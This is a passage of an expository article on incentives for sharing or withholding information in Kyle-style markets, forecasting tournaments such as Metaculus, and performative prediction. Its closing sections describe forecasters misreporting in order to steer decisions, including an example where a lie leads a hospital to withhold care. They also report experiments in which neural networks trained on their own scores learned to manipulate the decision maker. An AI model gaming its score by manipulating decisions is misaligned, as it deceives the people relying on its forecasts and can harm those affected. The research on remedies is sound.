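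The trader in this model never bluffs, meaning that it always buys when the price is below the true value and sells when the price is above it. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) explains that the trader takes the market maker's pricing rule as given, so adding a random amount to an order would only move it away from the most profitable size. The noise traders' orders already hide the informed trader's. The market maker can never predict from the total orders so far whether the informed trader will buy or sell next. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) calls this property inconspicuousness.

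Gradual release also depends on the trader having a single stock of information and no reason to hurry. Vives describes a 2007 model by Chau and Vayanos in which new private information keeps arriving and the price impact is the same whether the trader acts quickly or slowly. Even slight impatience therefore makes it trade fast, and as trading becomes more frequent, the price comes close to reflecting everything the trader knows. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, found that risk-averse traders also use their information rapidly, even without rivals, because waiting exposes them to future price swings.

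### Rivals who know the same thing

A lone trader can save information for later because nobody else will use it in the meantime, but two traders who both know $v$ can't rely on that. Even in a single round, they reveal two thirds of the information between them, compared with half for a lone trader, because each ignores how its own order worsens the other's price. With both standard deviations at one, their combined profit is 0.47, less than a lone trader's 0.5.

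Competition has a much larger effect over several rounds. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that even two traders with the same information compete so aggressively that their trades reveal most of it very quickly, whereas the single insider in Kyle's model reveals it slowly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, the competing traders reveal all of it immediately. Hardly any noise traders have arrived by then, so the informed traders have almost nobody to profit from.

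### Rivals who know different things

Rivals usually know different things, and they can learn from each other through the total order. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) gave each trader a separate noisy estimate of $v$ and varied the correlation between the estimates. In their simulated examples, prices revealed less when the estimates were less correlated. Traders with positively correlated estimates competed hard at first, but after enough rounds the correlation given public information became negative, and they began to wait for each other.

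This change happens because the price reveals the traders' combined information but not which trader knows which part. Suppose an asset's value is the sum of two numbers with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and each of two traders knows a different one. At the start, either number alone accounts for 75% of the market maker's uncertainty about the value, so the traders have largely the same information and each trades quickly to use it before the other does.

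As trading goes on, the market maker learns the sum of the numbers. A trader whose own number is high can then infer that the other's is probably low. Given public information, the correlation between the numbers falls to zero when two thirds of the original uncertainty is gone, and is negative after that. When 90% is gone, either number alone explains only 23% of what is left, although the two together still determine the value. The traders' information was largely substitutable at the start but has become complementary, which gives them a reason to wait.

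Each trader also learns more from the total order than the market maker does, because it can subtract its own trades. So, as Vives points out, an aggressive trade reveals more to the rival than to the market maker. Each trader prefers to hold back and let the other reveal information.

Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the continuous-time version and found that this waiting can outweigh the initial race. After some date, the price is less accurate than it would be with a single informed trader. So much private information remains near the end that market makers become extremely wary of any order, and the market approaches complete illiquidity. Competition therefore speeds up the release of shared information but can delay the last part of information spread among several people.

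### When traders have to disclose their trades

In the United States, a company's managers, directors and large shareholders must report their trades in its stock, and the regulator publishes the reports. In *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001) asked what happens in Kyle's market if the informed trader has to reveal each order before the next round.

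Kyle's strategy then fails, because if the order is always a fixed multiple of $v-p_0$, anyone who sees it can work out $v$. The market maker would hold the price at the inferred value whatever orders came next, so the trader could place a misleading first order and make unlimited profits in the second round. An equilibrium is possible only if the trader adds a random amount to its orders, so that disclosure reveals only part of what it knows.

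Why would it be willing to do this? Take two rounds, again with the standard deviation of the value and of the day's noise both at one. The equilibrium price impact is 0.5 in each round. After disclosure, market makers move their estimate by a full dollar for each unit that the informed trader bought, because they no longer have to allow for noise traders. If the initial gap between value and price is $g$ and the trader's first order is $x$, its expected profit over the two rounds is

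$$\underbrace{x\left(g-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)}_{\text{first round}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(g-x)^2}_{\text{second round}}=\frac{g^2}{2}.$$

The size of the first order doesn't affect the trader's expected total profit, because later trading offsets whatever the trader gains or loses on it. The trader can buy a lot, do nothing or even sell an underpriced asset, so it is willing to choose partly at random. In equilibrium, its first order is $g/2$ plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. One first order in four goes in the wrong direction, meaning that the trader knowingly sells an underpriced asset or buys an overpriced one. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and offer it as a new explanation for why insiders sometimes trade in the opposite direction to the one expected.

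With more rounds, the early orders are even more random. In the formulas that Vives reports, random trading makes up 90% of the variance of the trader's first order when there are ten rounds. This share falls in each later round, and the last order has no random part.

Disclosure still speeds up learning. In the two-round example, 50% of the original uncertainty remains after the first disclosure, compared with 69% after the first round of an ordinary Kyle market. Disclosure also removes everything the trader could have gained by spreading out its trades. Its expected profit stays at 0.5, the same as in a single round, however many rounds the day has. When trading is continuous, that is half of what it would earn without disclosure.

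These results assume a single risk-neutral trader. Cao, Ma and Ye (2015), in *Disclosure, Learning, and Coordination*, cite work by Zhang in which disclosure makes prices less accurate, because a risk-averse trader hurries less when it faces less future price risk. In their own model, two traders hold different pieces of information and disclose every trade. Disclosure makes prices more accurate at all times, but it can also raise the traders' profits. Each trader knows the random part of its own trades, so it learns more from the disclosures than the public does. If each trader's own information is very imprecise, this extra learning makes them wait much less to trade, and they can gain more from it than they lose from reduced secrecy. With more than two traders, disclosure always lowers their profits.

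### Trading first and publishing afterwards

An informed trader sometimes wants to share what it has found after it has traded. For example, an investor may buy shares in an undervalued company and then publish the research behind the purchase. In *Rational Information Leakage*, Indjejikian, Lu and Yang model an informed trader who can choose to leak information to others, and point out that a leak reduces the trader's advantage. A trader who has finished buying has much less of that advantage left to lose.

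A small change to Kyle's one-round market shows what the trader could gain by publishing its information after buying. Suppose the trader has to sell before the asset's value $v$ is certain to become public, perhaps because its investors want their money back, and that its sale doesn't move the price. Let $h$ be the chance that $v$ becomes public in time without the trader's help. If it doesn't, the trader sells at the price it paid and earns nothing, so a trader who stays silent expects to earn $h\,\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$. If the trader publishes convincing evidence after buying, the price moves to $v$ immediately and it expects to earn $\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$.

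With both standard deviations at one and $h=0.2$, a trader who stays silent earns 0.1, and one who publishes after trading earns 0.5. The order is the same size in both cases, because $h$ scales the profit from every possible order equally. Publishing before the trade would earn the trader nothing, since the market maker would set the price at $v$ from the start. Publishing afterwards helps only a trader who has to exit early, because one who can hold the asset until its value becomes public earns the full 0.5 anyway.

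A reward for accurate prices over a short period can therefore encourage disclosure, but only after the trader has taken its position. The evidence also has to be checkable, because if people believed whatever the trader published, the trader would earn more by exaggerating.

### Hidden orders and visible forecasts

Kyle's market and a market scoring rule both pay people for information that moves a price. In Kyle's market, noise conceals who is informed, so the trader can trade on its information gradually without having to lie. Under a market scoring rule, however, every trade is visible, much as in the market with compulsory disclosure.

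Noise traders also fund the profits of Kyle's informed trader, while a scoring-rule market's sponsor pays for information directly. An exchange that tries to combine the two by hiding orders from its own pricing rule also pays. Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy*, studied cryptocurrency exchanges that add random noise to the order total before an automatic rule sets the price. When the added noise, the asset's value and the noise traders' orders each have a standard deviation of one, adding the noise raises the informed trader's profit from 0.50 to 0.71 and reduces the noise traders' losses from 0.50 to 0.35. The people who fund the exchange lose the other 0.35.

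*Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (Viswanathan and Xing, 2026) lets the trader decide how much to spend on research before trading. In this model, the trader buys more precise information when the market is noisier, because it can hide its orders better.

A trader who is the only one with private information has a reason to hold back in Kyle's market, but not under a market scoring rule. Under the scoring rule, every route to the same final forecast pays the same total, so the trader gains nothing by waiting. In Kyle's market, new noise traders keep arriving, and the informed trader can profit from them only while the price is still wrong.

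## What changes when forecasters are ranked against each other?

Unlike these markets, many forecasting websites and tournaments compare forecasters with one another, so one person's gain is another's loss. A forecaster can lose just because a rival has become better informed.

### What a gift of information costs

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events for points, medals and sometimes money. It compares its users with a peer score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everybody else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. With $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ receives

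$$100\left[S(r_i,x)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}S(r_j,x)\right],$$

where $S$ uses natural logarithms. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a payment of this form in 2004, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*.

If everyone reports at the same moment, reporting honestly is still the best strategy, because a forecaster's report can't affect the rivals' scores. But if the forecaster shares evidence that moves a rival from $r_j$ to the better-informed probability $p$, the rival's expected score rises by the relative entropy between the two, and the forecaster loses $100/(n-1)$ times that amount.

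Suppose three rivals say 60% and one forecaster has evidence that the chance is really 90%. A forecaster who keeps the evidence private and reports 90% expects to score

$$100\left[0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\right]\approx 22.6 .$$

Each rival loses 7.5 points on average. If one rival learns of the evidence and adopts the 90% forecast, the forecaster's expected score drops to 15.1. If all three do, it drops to zero, even though the forecaster's prediction is as good as before.

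Under absolute scoring, sharing information would not lower the forecaster's expected score. On the same scale, where a perfect forecast scores zero, the forecaster would expect a plain logarithmic score of −32.5 whatever the rivals knew, and sharing would raise each rival's expected score from −55.1 to −32.5.

A public leaderboard undoes this, because people who care about their position care about other people's scores, however the site calculates them. With a prize for first place, a forecaster loses even more by sharing. In the example, a forecaster who keeps quiet has a 90% chance of finishing first. If the forecaster shares the evidence and everyone adopts it, all four tie, and each has a 25% chance of the prize.

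Traders in a market hurry to report information that overlaps with their rivals' own. Under a peer score, even this information isn't worth explaining, because the explanation earns the forecaster nothing and the extra information can only raise the expected scores of rivals who know how to use it.

### Thirty days

Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question, so a forecaster earns points from a good forecast for as long as it stands and rivals haven't matched it. Suppose a question stays open for 30 days and one forecaster has the evidence from the first day. If rivals can see the forecast and copy it after two days, the forecaster leads for two of the 30 days and earns $22.6\times 2/30$, or 1.5 points. If the site hides all forecasts until the close, the lead lasts all 30 days and the forecaster earns the full 22.6 points.

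The table shows what the forecaster expects to earn by moving from 60% to 90% at different times, without explaining why.

| Time of the move | Forecasts visible, rivals copy after two days | Forecasts hidden until the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the opening | 1.5 | 22.6 |
| After 15 days | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| After 28 days | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A forecaster loses 0.75 points for each day of delay when forecasts are hidden. With visible forecasts, the forecaster gets a two-day lead whenever they choose to take it, so the score no longer rewards promptness. The only reason to hurry is that somebody else might find the evidence first.

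Hiding forecasts doesn't give forecasters a reason to explain them. A forecaster who reports 90% on the first day and posts the evidence in a public comment will lead only until rivals act on the comment. If that takes two days, the forecaster gives up 21.1 points by posting it.

Metaculus falls between the two columns. Many of its tournament questions begin with a hidden period, when nobody can see the community prediction, the site's pooled forecast. Metaculus introduced this period so that forecasters couldn't "piggy-back on the work of others". It lasts two to three days by default, according to Metaculus, and sometimes weeks in a tournament. With a three-day hidden period and the same two-day lag in copying, a forecaster who reported at the opening would lead for five days and earn 3.8 points.

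Once the hidden period ends, rivals see a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, not each individual forecast, as that calculation assumes. One forecast of 90% among many of 60% barely moves the median, so a forecaster who alone has good evidence can submit a forecast immediately and keep most of the lead, provided that they don't explain their reasoning. The lead is harder to keep when several people have the same evidence, because their forecasts together move the median.

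Metaculus also calculates a "spot" peer score, which normally counts only the forecasts in place when the community prediction appears. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) used a similar format, dividing a $10,000 pool according to a single snapshot of forecasts on 17 January. After the snapshot, a contestant can explain everything without losing prize money. But the contest pays nothing for later updates, so a contestant who learns something in March can't win money by reporting it.

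### The case against the platforms

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argued that tournaments based on comparative accuracy discourage people from sharing information and can encourage them to spread false information. They noted that most forecasts on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had blank comments. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, eight of the ten top-ranked forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and two of them on fewer than 2%. One forecaster in the top ten said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share".

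The admission is better evidence of the motive than the comment rates. Writing comments takes time, and many people would skip them even if no prize were at stake. One of the ten commented on 60% of questions under the same rules as the rest.

Sempere and Lawsen had posted an earlier version of their argument online, and a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, replied to it. The developer agreed that forecasters have a reason to keep new evidence to themselves, but pointed out that everyone on the site can see their probabilities and so can notice when someone argues for 40% while forecasting 90%.

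This is an advantage of visible forecasts that a site loses by hiding them. In the example with three rivals, a forecaster who could persuade them all to lower their forecasts to 40% would expect 55.1 points, more than double the reward for staying silent. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider misleading information an urgent problem in 2021, but they thought it could become one if contests grew. They cited a doubtful poll of a US Senate race, after which the price of one candidate's shares on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The pollster denied trying to move the market.

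In late 2023, Metaculus began using separate baseline and peer scores in place of its old points and its "relative score", which compared each forecaster with the median of the others. The baseline score is absolute and measures a forecast against chance. Metaculus credits Sempere with suggesting the idea behind the peer score, which it valued because it adjusts for the difficulty of questions and discourages fewer newcomers. These changes did not remove the penalty for helping a rival.

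In March 2024 Metaculus also changed how it divides prize money. A forecaster's share of the pool is now proportional to the square of their total peer score, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters and a $1,000 pool, where the top three score 1,200, 600 and 300 and win $762, $190 and $48. If the leader's total includes 22.6 points from private evidence of the kind described above, publishing that evidence would cost the leader about $11. Telling only the runner-up would cost about the same, because they are the leader's main rival for the money.

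The new formula penalises lateness more heavily. A forecaster who joins halfway through now wins about 25% of what they would have won by starting on time, down from 39%. This rewards people for forecasting early, but again not for explaining their forecasts early.

Other changes reward or require explanations, but separately from the forecasting score. Metaculus now awards medals for comments that other users vote for. In its tournaments for AI forecasting programs, Metaculus (2026) requires developers to complete a survey about how their programs work before they can collect a prize. The summer 2026 tournament had a prize pool of $50,000. Because the survey comes after the event, it can spread good methods without giving away an advantage on open questions, but developers who plan to enter again may still prefer to reveal little.

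### Misreporting to win

Contests can also make people distort the forecast itself, even if nobody sees it until the end. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters competing for one prize, where the first believes an event has an 80% chance and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster instead reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

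In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed two forecasters who each cared about both their own score and beating the other. Such forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe, according to a summary of the result by Witkowski and colleagues. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest run by the data-science site Kaggle described a similar approach. He modelled the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

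More questions weaken this incentive because luck matters less. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the true distribution of every answer and faced 30 weaker rivals. In a tournament of five questions, honest forecasting put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of the five forecasts raised that to 17.3%. Beyond roughly ten questions, distorting any one forecast helped much less.

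Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that even long contests do not make everyone honest. A forecaster who is far ahead may want to hedge, by reporting less extreme probabilities than they believe, to reduce the chance of being overtaken.

A small version of their example shows why. One forecaster knows that each of ten independent events has a 90% chance of happening, while the only rival knows nothing and says 50% every time. Under the Brier score, the informed forecaster beats the rival by reporting 90% if more than 70% of the events happen, and by reporting 70% if more than 60% happen. With ties split evenly, hedging to 70% raises the chance of winning from 96% to 99%, although it lowers the expected score.

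Monroe and colleagues showed that this kind of hedge stays worthwhile however many events there are, but the possible gain shrinks quickly as events are added. With 32 events, the honest forecaster in this example wins more than 99.9% of the time without hedging. They also found that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each thinks they could win and is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

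Exaggeration and hedging need different remedies from withholding. Sealing all forecasts until the end stops rivals from copying them, but contestants still have the same reasons to take or avoid risks. Awarding the prize by a suitably designed lottery, as Witkowski and colleagues propose, makes honest reports optimal. But each forecaster's chance of winning still depends on how far they outscore the others, so giving a rival evidence lowers their own chance.

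Exaggerating and withholding also affect the pooled forecast differently. An exaggerated forecast still shows which way the private evidence points, but no method of averaging can recover evidence that nobody has reported. Lichtendahl and colleagues found in 2013 that, in a common model of public and private information, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

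### When the organiser should keep results secret

Contestants learn from leaderboards as well as from each other's comments. If a prize goes unclaimed for months, each team may conclude that the problem has no solution and give up. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, studied when an organiser should hide contestants' progress to prevent this. In their model, contestants choose how hard to work on an innovation that may be impossible, and the organiser needs only one success.

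In one example, two contestants compete over two rounds for a $100 prize. The innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is, each contestant who works in a round has a 60% chance of succeeding in that round. Working costs $9 per round. Only the organiser and the successful contestant see a success when it happens.

If the organiser announces every success and gives the whole prize to whoever succeeds first, both contestants work in the first round. If both fail, each lowers their estimate of the probability that the innovation is feasible to 14%. Another attempt is then worth at most $8.28, even to a contestant working alone, so both stop. The organiser gets the innovation 42% of the time.

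Now suppose the organiser says nothing until the end and splits the prize equally if both succeed. A contestant who failed in the first round doesn't know how the other did. If the other succeeded, the innovation is feasible and half the prize is still available. Averaged over both possibilities, another attempt is worth $9.94, so both contestants keep working. The organiser's chance of getting the innovation rises to 49%.

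The organiser has to both hide results and share the prize, because neither helps alone. If the first success takes the whole prize, hiding results doesn't help because a contestant who is still working can win only if the other has failed. If the organiser shares the prize but announces results, the contestants are as discouraged after two failures as they would be without sharing.

More generally, let $\lambda$ be the rate at which effort produces a success if the innovation is feasible, $w$ the prize, $c$ the cost of effort and $N$ the number of contestants. Halac and colleagues compared contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. They proved that if $\lambda w/N>c$, it is best to keep successes secret and split the prize equally among the contestants who succeed. If $\lambda w/2<c$, it is best to announce successes and pay only the first. Between these cases, the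 organiser should stay silent until a certain number of contestants have succeeded, then announce that this number has been reached.

A contestant who announced their success might discourage rivals, who would have to share the prize, or encourage them by showing that success is possible. When $\lambda w/N>c$, the encouragement always outweighs the discouragement, so a successful contestant prefers to keep quiet, as the organiser wants.

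The result applies most directly to contests for building a better prediction program, where the sponsor needs only the finished product. In the Netflix Prize, for example, contestants competed to improve the company's film recommendations by 10%. Forecasting sites differ because their sponsors want information along the way as well as effort.

### Why some people share anyway

Many forecasters do explain their predictions. Some want a reputation for good analysis, and comments build that better than probabilities alone. Publishing an argument also invites others to find its mistakes. Despite their criticism, Sempere and Lawsen described Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as having healthy communities that frown on pursuing accuracy at other forecasters' expense. They worried that such norms would weaken as prizes grew, because forecasters who share information would fall in the rankings below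 those who don't.

Others share because they expect something in return. In *Quid pro quo*, Blume and Park (2022) describe two rival journalists investigating a chemical spill. Each has narrowed the culprit down to two factories, and both know that only one factory is on both lists. If one journalist names a factory from her list, there is a 50% chance that it is the culprit, in which case her rival publishes first. But if her rival stays silent, she learns that the culprit is the other factory on her list, and she gets the story. With longer lists, the two can take turns revealing a little at a time.

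The exchange can start only if getting the story is worth more than twice what a journalist loses when the rival gets it. A peer score with only two forecasters doesn't meet this condition, because one forecaster's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no exchange can benefit both.

When a forecaster in a large field shares evidence with one rival, most of the resulting loss falls on the other rivals. With 100 rivals, sharing the evidence in the earlier example with one of them lowers the forecaster's score by 0.2 points and raises that rival's by 22.6. If the rival shares equally useful evidence on another question, both gain more than 22 points overall, while the other 99 lose points.

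Stein (2008), in *Conversations among Competitors*, concluded that competitors will exchange ideas honestly if each needs the other's latest thought to come up with the next one. Complementary information keeps these conversations going, whereas in a prediction market it makes traders wait. In Stein's model, undeveloped ideas can travel far through a network of competitors, while more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups.

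## What if publishing a forecast changes the outcome?

Many forecasts affect the events they predict. A traffic forecast affects which roads people take, and a warning about a weak bank can lead its customers to withdraw their money. The theory of contests and markets assumes that a forecaster's report changes what rivals know but not the event itself. When a forecast does affect the event, an agent paid for accuracy can gain by choosing what to publish, or when, even if it has no rivals and receives only one payment.

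### The forecast that comes true and the one that scores best

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A performative forecast can be good in two ways. It is self-consistent, or a "fixed point", if it matches the chance of the event once people have reacted to it. It is "performatively optimal" if it has the best expected score, counting its effect on the outcome.

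An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that publishing a probability $p$ that a new product will catch on makes the actual chance $q=0.2+0.6p$. The forecaster pays the Brier loss, which is one minus the Brier score, so lower is better. Its expected loss is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)\;=\;0.20+0.20\,p(1-p).$$

The first term on the left is the penalty for a wrong probability, and the second is the penalty for an uncertain outcome. A forecaster normally controls only the first, but this one controls both. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and it has the highest expected loss, 0.25. Publishing 0 or 1 has an expected loss of only 0.20, although either forecast is off by 20 percentage points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, in which the usual methods of finding a self-consistent model produce the model with the highest loss.

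Whether a program would publish 0.5 or an extreme depends on how it learns. Suppose its developers repeatedly retrain it to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast. Starting from 0.9, it would move to 0.74, then 0.64, and eventually settle at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges to a self-consistent model if the loss function is suitably curved and outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. But a program that compares the scores it would earn from different forecasts would choose 0 or 1.

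Self-consistency doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how a published forecast affects the chance of a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, so a forecaster could honestly publish any of them. Under the Brier loss, a forecast of 100% scores best in this example, and publishing it raises the actual chance of a run to about 95%. Checking forecasts against outcomes may not expose this kind of influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while making predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

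### A warning that people act on

Some forecasts are meant to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a timely prediction that a patient may develop a medical condition.

Suppose a forecaster has evidence of a coming outbreak. If it publishes a forecast $p$ early, people take precautions and the chance of an outbreak becomes $0.8-0.6p$. If it waits until nobody can act, the chance stays at 0.8. The forecaster incurs the Brier loss once, on the forecast it publishes.

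| What the forecaster does | Chance of an outbreak | Expected Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes 1 early | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Publishes 0.8 early | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Publishes 0.5 early | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stays silent, then publishes 0.8 too late | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Every early forecast loses at least 0.25, so the forecaster does best by waiting. The late forecast is honest, and it scores well because an outbreak with a chance of 0.8 is more predictable than one with a chance of 0.5. The score does not penalize the forecaster for the extra 30 outbreaks in every hundred.

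Scoring only the forecaster's final report would not fix this. A forecaster who stayed silent would still lose 0.16, and one who gave an honest early warning of 0.5 would still lose 0.25. The forecaster could also reduce the loss to 0.16 by publishing 1 early and correcting it to 0.2 at the end. The exaggerated warning would protect people better than an honest one, but only until they learned to discount the warnings.

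Forecasters sometimes choose short horizons for legitimate reasons. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, cite a Covid-19 project that made only short-term forecasts because new public health measures would have little time to affect the numbers. The short horizon makes the forecasts easier to evaluate but less useful for deciding on those measures.

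### How far a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes the self-consistent forecast optimal, even when there is only one such forecast and the forecaster's influence is dampened. If the function describing how outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at the extremes.

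The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Let $L$ be the most the actual chance can change per unit change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event, the paper's bound for the Brier rule implies that the best-scoring forecast $p$ is wrong by at most $L\,|p-0.5|$. If $L$ is 0.1, the forecaster would misreport by no more than 5 percentage points. In the paper's simulations where the actual chance changed linearly with the forecast, the worst cases reached the bound whenever $L$ was 0.5 or less. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors above 5–10% were common.

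For two outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as the sponsor likes. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more valuable at some probabilities than at others. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error, however extreme its payments. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation for a two-outcome model with audits.

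These results concern what a forecaster publishes, not when. The two-outcome rules still favour one end of the probability scale. In the outbreak example, a rule that favours low probabilities would reward the early warning and one that favours high probabilities would reward silence, so the sponsor would have to decide in advance which outcome it wanted.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

A forecast often affects the outcome only by changing what somebody decides to do. In that case, the decision maker can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each possible action. Boeken and colleagues proved that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

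But a correct forecast may still not be the one that scores best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital where one type of patient has a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care. If the hospital gives extra care only when the predicted risk exceeds 70%, the best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying, so the forecast is off by only 20 percentage points.

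A forecaster asked for conditional forecasts can still improve its expected score by lying, at the patient's expense. Suppose the patient's risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital provides the care and the forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast is then correct and has an expected loss of only 0.09, and nobody can test the false 95% forecast because the patient never receives the care.

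Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. As Hudson explains, their theorem covers a decision maker who consults a single forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast. If the forecaster is paid by a symmetric scoring rule, which treats all outcomes alike, no such rule always leads to the best action. Symmetry matters because without it the decision maker would have to build its own values into the payment.

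Paying for improvement on an existing forecast, as a market does, doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company uses a market to choose between investing in solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5, but the last expert to trade knows that the figure for solar should be 1/3. If the expert only corrects that figure, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

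Chen and colleagues showed that a decision maker can guarantee honest forecasts only by giving every action, including bad ones, some chance of being chosen. Even then, the guarantee covers only myopic experts, meaning those who ignore how their current forecast affects their later rewards.

Boeken and colleagues showed that ordinary proper scoring rules fail more generally when forecasts affect outcomes, and proposed two remedies. One pays the forecaster mainly for how good the outcome is for the decision maker, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. In the hospital example, extra care raises the chance of survival by 70 percentage points. If the forecaster earns one unit when the patient survives, an accuracy bonus of less than 0.7 could never make it worthwhile to steer the hospital away from extra care. But the sponsor must be able to put numbers on its preferences and know roughly how much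 better the best action is than the next best.

The other remedy removes the penalty for an uncertain outcome from the score. If at least two comparable cases follow the same forecast and action, the sponsor can estimate the penalty for a wrong probability by itself. For the Brier rule, with a forecast of $f$ and an observed frequency of $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, the estimate is

$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

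In the product example, this would make 0.5 the best forecast, with an expected penalty of zero compared with 0.04 for publishing 0 or 1. In the outbreak example, an early forecast of 0.5 and a late forecast of 0.8 would both have a penalty of zero, so the forecaster would no longer have a reason to wait, but it would also have no reason to warn anyone.

### Paying two forecasters the difference

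Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two forecasters. Each gives a conditional forecast for every action, and the decision maker then chooses an action. Each forecaster receives its own score for that action minus the average score of the others, which is in effect a peer score. With two forecasters, a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the decision towards it.

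The decision maker also has to follow a rule when forecasters disagree, which in the main version is to believe the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster tells the hospital that patients who get extra care have a 95% risk of dying, while the other honestly says 20%. The hospital believes the 20% and provides the care. This time it tests the lie, so the liar expects to lose 0.56 to the honest forecaster. If both forecasters lie, either can gain by switching to the truth.

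Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew all the true probabilities. Each forecaster does strictly better by being honest about that action and gains nothing by lying about the others. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this kind can achieve this. With two forecasters, the decision maker can average their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, provided its preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

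The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probability of each outcome under each action. Hudson suggests relaxing this assumption in future work.

Hudson (2024), an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, trained small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training took into account how each forecast would affect the decision maker's choice, which gave the networks a direct incentive to manipulate that choice. Networks trained on their own scores made the most accurate forecasts for the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

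A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the decision. Both forecasts came from the same network, with random parts of it switched off each time, so the experiment tested whether the method tolerates small disagreements. It didn't test how the method works when one forecaster has evidence that the other lacks.

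### The cost of informing a rival

Zero-sum pay is also a relative score, so, as in contests, a forecaster loses by making its rival better informed. This can't happen in Hudson's model, because both forecasters already know everything relevant. They also can't choose when to report. Even in the search procedure Hudson describes, which has several rounds of forecasts, the decision maker sets the schedule. The main models of Oesterheld and colleagues and of Boeken and colleagues have a single forecaster and no choice of timing. In Chen and colleagues' decision market, experts do see and learn from each other's reports, but the guarantee of honesty doesn't cover experts who plan ahead.

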